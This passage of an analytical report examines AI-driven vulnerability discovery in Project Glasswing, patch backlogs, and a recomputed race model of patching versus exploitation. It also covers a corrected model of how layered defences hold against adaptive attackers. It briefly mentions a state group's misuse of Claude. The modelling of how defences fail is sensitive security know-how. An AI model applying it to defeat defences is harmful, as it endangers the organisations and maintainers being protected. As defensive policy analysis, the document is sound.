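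The totals from other partners are large but harder to interpret. By May 22 they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities found from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Both totals count flaws found, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products.

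Fixes are easier to see in open-source software because anyone can inspect the code. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in such software, and Openwall (2026) preserved the May figures for reported and patched flaws.

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
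| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Some of those reports may be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. Security firms reviewed 6,376 other candidates and confirmed 94 percent as real. That rate slightly overstates the model's performance, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The dashboard's patches are those that maintainers have released, and they protect only people who install them.

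The main obstacle was that too few people had time to make repairs. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Companies checking their own code moved faster, and patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a less capable Claude model. The inventive searcher therefore did the most visible good where the code's owner had staff to deal with the results, and it produced a backlog where volunteers had to do the work, much as Lohn and Jackson feared. A searcher that was only faster would have run into the same problem.

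Some outsiders are less impressed with the vulnerabilities Mythos found. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models, and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to check its data. Anthropic has since published details of more of the open-source flaws, but its own statements are still the main evidence for the partners' totals.

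VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. That was about 0.5 percent of the year's entries, and attackers had exploited only two of the 442. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to judge nine.

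Part of VulnCheck's criticism goes too far. It counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard gives 629. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that Claude had found twice, but VulnCheck treats the more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives better evidence of such overlap, counting 18 findings that had patches before Anthropic reported them. That number is small, but it leaves out any flaw that an attacker found and kept secret.

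There are also several possible explanations for why only two flaws are known to have been exploited. Most of what Claude found may have been of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects. Secrecy and early fixes may also have kept attackers away, or victims may not have noticed attacks. So far there is little public evidence that Glasswing's discoveries have helped attackers, which was the harm that worried Lohn and Jackson. Nor do the figures show that software has become much safer. In October, Anthropic (2026) itself wrote that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

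The numbers don't show whether Mythos has the very low α of CSET's inventive searcher. Measuring α would require one model to search the same software for a long time, and Anthropic kept adding both models and projects. Defenders more urgently need to know how long they will have the better searcher. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the project, including some in power, water and healthcare, and promised to shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Anyone who can run such a model will then be able to find the flaws that maintainers have not fixed.

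## Patching against exploitation, and the conditions for a defender's advantage

A discovered flaw does harm only if attackers can use it on machines that still lack the fix. Lohn and Jackson's third model tracks patching and exploitation from the day a vulnerability becomes public. It combines the time taken to write the patch, install it, and write an exploit.

### The race model

About 78 percent of vulnerabilities have a patch before anyone discloses them. The model covers the other 22 percent. For these, the share with a patch after t days is:

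share with a patch = 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

This is a Weibull curve, a common way to describe waiting times. The 18.2 sets the scale in days. The exponent, 0.57, is below 1, so developers become less likely to fix a flaw the longer it goes unpatched. Half of the patches arrive within ten days, but the slow ones raise the average to 29 days.

Installation is much slower. Once a patch exists, the share of machines that have it after t days is:

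share installed = 1 − e^(−t/144)

Here the same fraction of the unpatched machines installs the patch each day. Half have it by day 100, and the average delay before installation is 144 days, about five times the average time taken to write the patch.

For attackers, the model uses records from ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits:

share with an exploit = 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

This formula puts the share of flaws with exploits at about 13 percent on the first day and half by day 50. Its last factor slows the growth, because some flaws never get an exploit. After day 442 that factor makes the share fall, which is impossible because existing exploits still count, but the first year is unaffected.

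Exposure is the share of machines without the patch multiplied by the share of vulnerabilities with an exploit. To find the unpatched share, the model adds the wait for the patch to the wait for installation, across every possible combination of the two. The companion paper's printed formula for this multiplies two cumulative shares, which does not produce a probability. Replacing one of them with the daily rate of new patches does produce one, and it reproduces the published results, in which exposure peaks at 41 percent on day 55 and is still 8.5 percent after a year.

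Lohn and Jackson then change the speeds and compare exposure at day 100. The figures below are recomputed from the published equations, and the last row is a combination added for this report.

| Scenario | Exposed at day 100 | Change from historical speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Historical speeds | 37% | |
| Instant patch writing | 31% | −17% |
| Installation five times faster | 10% | −75% |
| Instant exploit writing | 60% | +61% |
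| Instant exploits and instant patches | 50% | +33% |
| Instant exploits, installation five times faster | 15% | −59% |

Most rows match the brief's figures, in which exposure rises 60 percent with instant exploits, rises 30 percent when exploits and patches are both written instantly, and falls about 20 percent with instant patches alone. The exception is faster installation, which Lohn and Jackson say would decrease exposure by "400 percent". Exposure can't fall by more than 100 percent, so they probably meant that it would fall to about a quarter of its original level. They also say that instant patch writing would achieve "twenty times less", apparently because 400 is twenty times 20. The falls are actually 75 and 17 percent, so faster installation reduces exposure by a little over four times as much.

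The factor of twenty is about right if the calculation includes the vulnerabilities the model leaves out. Those already have patches, so writing patches faster doesn't help with them. If the same installation and exploit curves apply to them, average exposure at day 100 is 32.5 percent. Writing patches instantly would lower that to 31.1 percent, while installing them five times as fast would lower it to 3.6 percent. The case for working on installation is therefore stronger than the corrected figures suggest.

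The table also shows why equal progress helps attackers. At historical speeds, defenders have some time to patch because half of the vulnerabilities have no exploit until day 50. If AI writes exploits instantly, every unpatched machine is exposed from the first day. Writing patches instantly removes a much shorter delay, and administrators still have to test and install them. In the model, the net effect favors attackers for more than eight months after disclosure.

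The model may understate how important patch writing will become, because it uses the same delay however many flaws developers have to fix. During Project Glasswing, described in the previous section, volunteer maintainers received more reports than they could handle. If a backlog made patch writing five times slower, exposure at day 100 would rise from 37 to 47 percent. Automated patch writing might then be useful mainly for keeping the delay from growing.

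### How the delays have changed

Exploit writing used to depend on scarce experts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 study in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and argues that AI could remove this limit by doing the experts' work. Attackers have become faster. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers measured an average time to exploitation of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and estimate −7 days for 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before a patch was available, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes as routine.

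These averages can't be used directly in the model, because they presumably cover only flaws that attackers used, and a few very early attacks can pull an average below zero. They still suggest that for the flaws attackers care about most, conditions are closer to instant exploit writing than to the historical curve. The 2022 advice is also limited, because defenders can't install a patch before it exists. Installing it still helps against later attackers. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which at least two groups exploited a flaw before the patch and three more did so after it.

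Meanwhile, organizations seem to have become slower to install patches. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, as reported by CyberScoop, examined more than 13,000 organizations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days.

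The 43-day median and the model's 100 days measure different things. Only 26 percent of flaws were fully fixed, and the median presumably leaves out the ones that organizations never finished fixing. A company that has missed one machine out of a thousand has not fully fixed the flaw, so the 26 percent figure doesn't mean that 74 percent of machines were open to attack.

AI is probably not the main reason for the slowdown so far. CIS's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organization in Verizon's study faced about 50 percent more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier. Exploiting vulnerabilities also overtook stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* says the researchers blamed this more on organizations' inability to keep up with patching than on AI-assisted attacks, though the magazine expects newer models to make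 the problem worse.

Patch writing has improved the most visibly. The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and fix flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, those systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. This is good evidence that software can write many patches by itself, but little evidence about installing them, because the teams didn't have to put their patches on a hospital's or a bank's working machines.

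Jessica Ji and Lohn draw the same distinction in a CyberScoop op-ed, *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). They argue that AI companies can write patches, but that it is harder to make sure the patches work and to install them without causing problems, especially in infrastructure that is fragile, understaffed and has to run all the time. Lohn also helped write the 2022 model, so the op-ed is not independent support for it. Verizon's figures do provide independent support, and they fit the claim that installation is the bottleneck.

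### Lohn's conditions for a defender's advantage

The race model compares a few technologies. In his 2025 paper, Lohn instead weighed the 66 arguments he had collected against five levels of AI, which he calls status quo, reliable and independent, expert, hard limits, and limit-breaking. He also considered how far developers could control access to the technology.

Lohn did not judge whether the arguments were true or how much each one mattered, so having nine for each side doesn't mean attackers and defenders are evenly matched. The other 48 arguments, which came from Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog, even include "overall attacker advantage" as a single item.

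In the brief, Lohn expects AI to do work that defenders currently can't finish, such as cleaning up old code, following long security standards and installing updates. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on whether AI does this work reliably and whether defenders keep up with the faster discovery of vulnerabilities and methods of attack.

Defenders need AI to be reliable because they can damage their own systems. In July 2024, a faulty software update disrupted banks, airlines and broadcasters around the world. If defenders can trust AI with routine work, though, they have the advantage of controlling the systems under attack. They can slow suspicious connections or require a person's approval to delete important files. They can also run powerful AI on large servers, while an attacker inside the network may have to use a small model to avoid attention.

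The second condition is not being met in many places. The backlog from Glasswing and the slower patching in Verizon's data both show that vulnerabilities are being found faster than they are fixed. This is consistent with the brief, in which Lohn wrote that a defensive advantage was "far from guaranteed". But on its own, the claim that defenders could gain more from AI gives the wrong idea of the current situation.

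Lohn expects attackers to gain in other ways even if individual attacks become harder. A government could prepare an attack quickly enough to use it in a crisis that had just begun. It could also regain lost access sooner and replace tools that defenders had discovered. If disrupting any one of a hundred targets would be enough, the ability to try all of them would matter more than the odds of success against each one. More attempts also mean more chances of accidental damage or escalation. Defenders might learn from inspecting the AI agents used against them, including how those agents make decisions, but attackers could keep changing the agents.

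These gains depend partly on how well defenders protect their systems. If nearly every attempt fails, the ability to make more attempts is worth less, and new attackers have less reason to start. Lohn therefore treats the outcome as something people can influence. The brief makes nine recommendations, five of which follow closely from his conditions.

He wants funders and developers to reward reliability over originality. An AI system that changes settings or writes patches without errors would help defenders, whereas attackers depend more on new ideas. This is close to the 2022 advice to prefer fast search tools to creative ones, and it has a similar weakness, because attackers also need reliability once they let an agent run a long operation. The Chinese group that Anthropic detected would have had less work checking Claude's results if Claude had been more reliable.

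Live patching, which installs a fix without restarting the machine, directly addresses the slowest part of the race between patching and exploitation. It would help most where concern about downtime delays patching. It would not reassure an administrator who fears that a patch will break something, or help an organization find every program that contains a flaw, which was a large part of the work after Log4shell.

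Lohn also recommends funding provable security, meaning software or hardware with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. This protects against the worst case, in which AI becomes extremely good at finding flaws, because no AI system could find a flaw that the proof rules out. When he wrote the brief, only a few small pieces of software and hardware had such proofs. He suggests simplifying some critical systems, and designing others around components with proofs, so that defenders have fewer parts to worry about.

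Built-in delays, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords, would reduce the benefit of attacking at machine speed. Lohn thinks these delays need not hinder defenders, although legitimate users would also have to wait for some approvals. Finally, he wants critical systems to keep manual controls, and their operators to keep practicing with them. People make mistakes and fall for phishing, but they can keep a power station or hospital running when its software fails.

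### Whether layered defenses can hold

The brief also calls layered defenses "promising" against large numbers of intelligent attackers. Seven months later, Lohn seemed less hopeful in his op-ed for *The National Interest*, where, according to CSET's summary, he warned that defense in depth could break down.

Lohn has not abandoned the idea, however. The brief's optimism rested on an early version of a mathematical paper, and the May 2026 version, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. In it, Lohn finds that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can make up for exponential increases in independent attacks. The op-ed therefore looks more like a warning about existing defenses than a reversal of the brief.

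In the simplest version of the model, each layer fails against a share p of attempts. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all n layers with probability p^n. With ten weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, about one attempt in 4,600 succeeds, so five attempts have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a breach.

Keeping the chance that low against five million attempts would take 27 layers. The 17 extra layers are a small increase compared with the millionfold increase in attacks, but they are a lot for an organization to buy and run, and Lohn acknowledges that added defenses can interfere with people's work. The layers also have to be independent. If one attempt in 100,000 finds a shortcut around all of them, such as a stolen administrator's password, at least one of five million attempts will almost certainly succeed, however many layers there are.

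Attackers that learn are much more dangerous. In Lohn's second version, once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for that attacker. With 15 layers that each stop 95 percent of attempts, an attacker who learns would fail only about 285 times before getting through, while one who started afresh each time would need about 33 billion billion attempts. Layers alone are then no real obstacle to an attacker who learns, and the defense depends on the defender noticing the failed attempts.

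If defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d, Lohn gives the chance that one attacker gets through unnoticed as:

chance = (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

The exponent is the average number of failures. With 15 layers and both p and d at 5 percent, Lohn finds that 100,000 separate attackers would together have less than a 5 percent chance of causing even one breach.

That result is too optimistic because it treats every attacker as having average luck. Among 100,000 attackers, some will break several layers in their first few tries and give defenders little to notice. Averaging over the different numbers of failures changes the formula to:

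chance = [p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))]^n

Each attacker now has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of succeeding, compared with 1 in 2.2 million under Lohn's formula, so the chance of at least one breach rises from about 4 percent to 99 percent. Bringing that chance back below 5 percent takes 22 layers.

Lohn's main point still holds after the correction, because each added layer cuts the attackers' chances by about half. But the number of layers needed depends heavily on how easily defenders can detect attackers. If AI made attackers half as easy to notice, 22 layers would almost certainly fail and defenders would need 38. The op-ed warns that defense in depth could work in principle but break down against adaptive attackers, and this is one way that could happen. The model also assumes that defenders who catch an intruder find and repair every layer the intruder broke. Verizon's figures suggest that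 many organizations have trouble completing repairs even when they know which flaw to fix.
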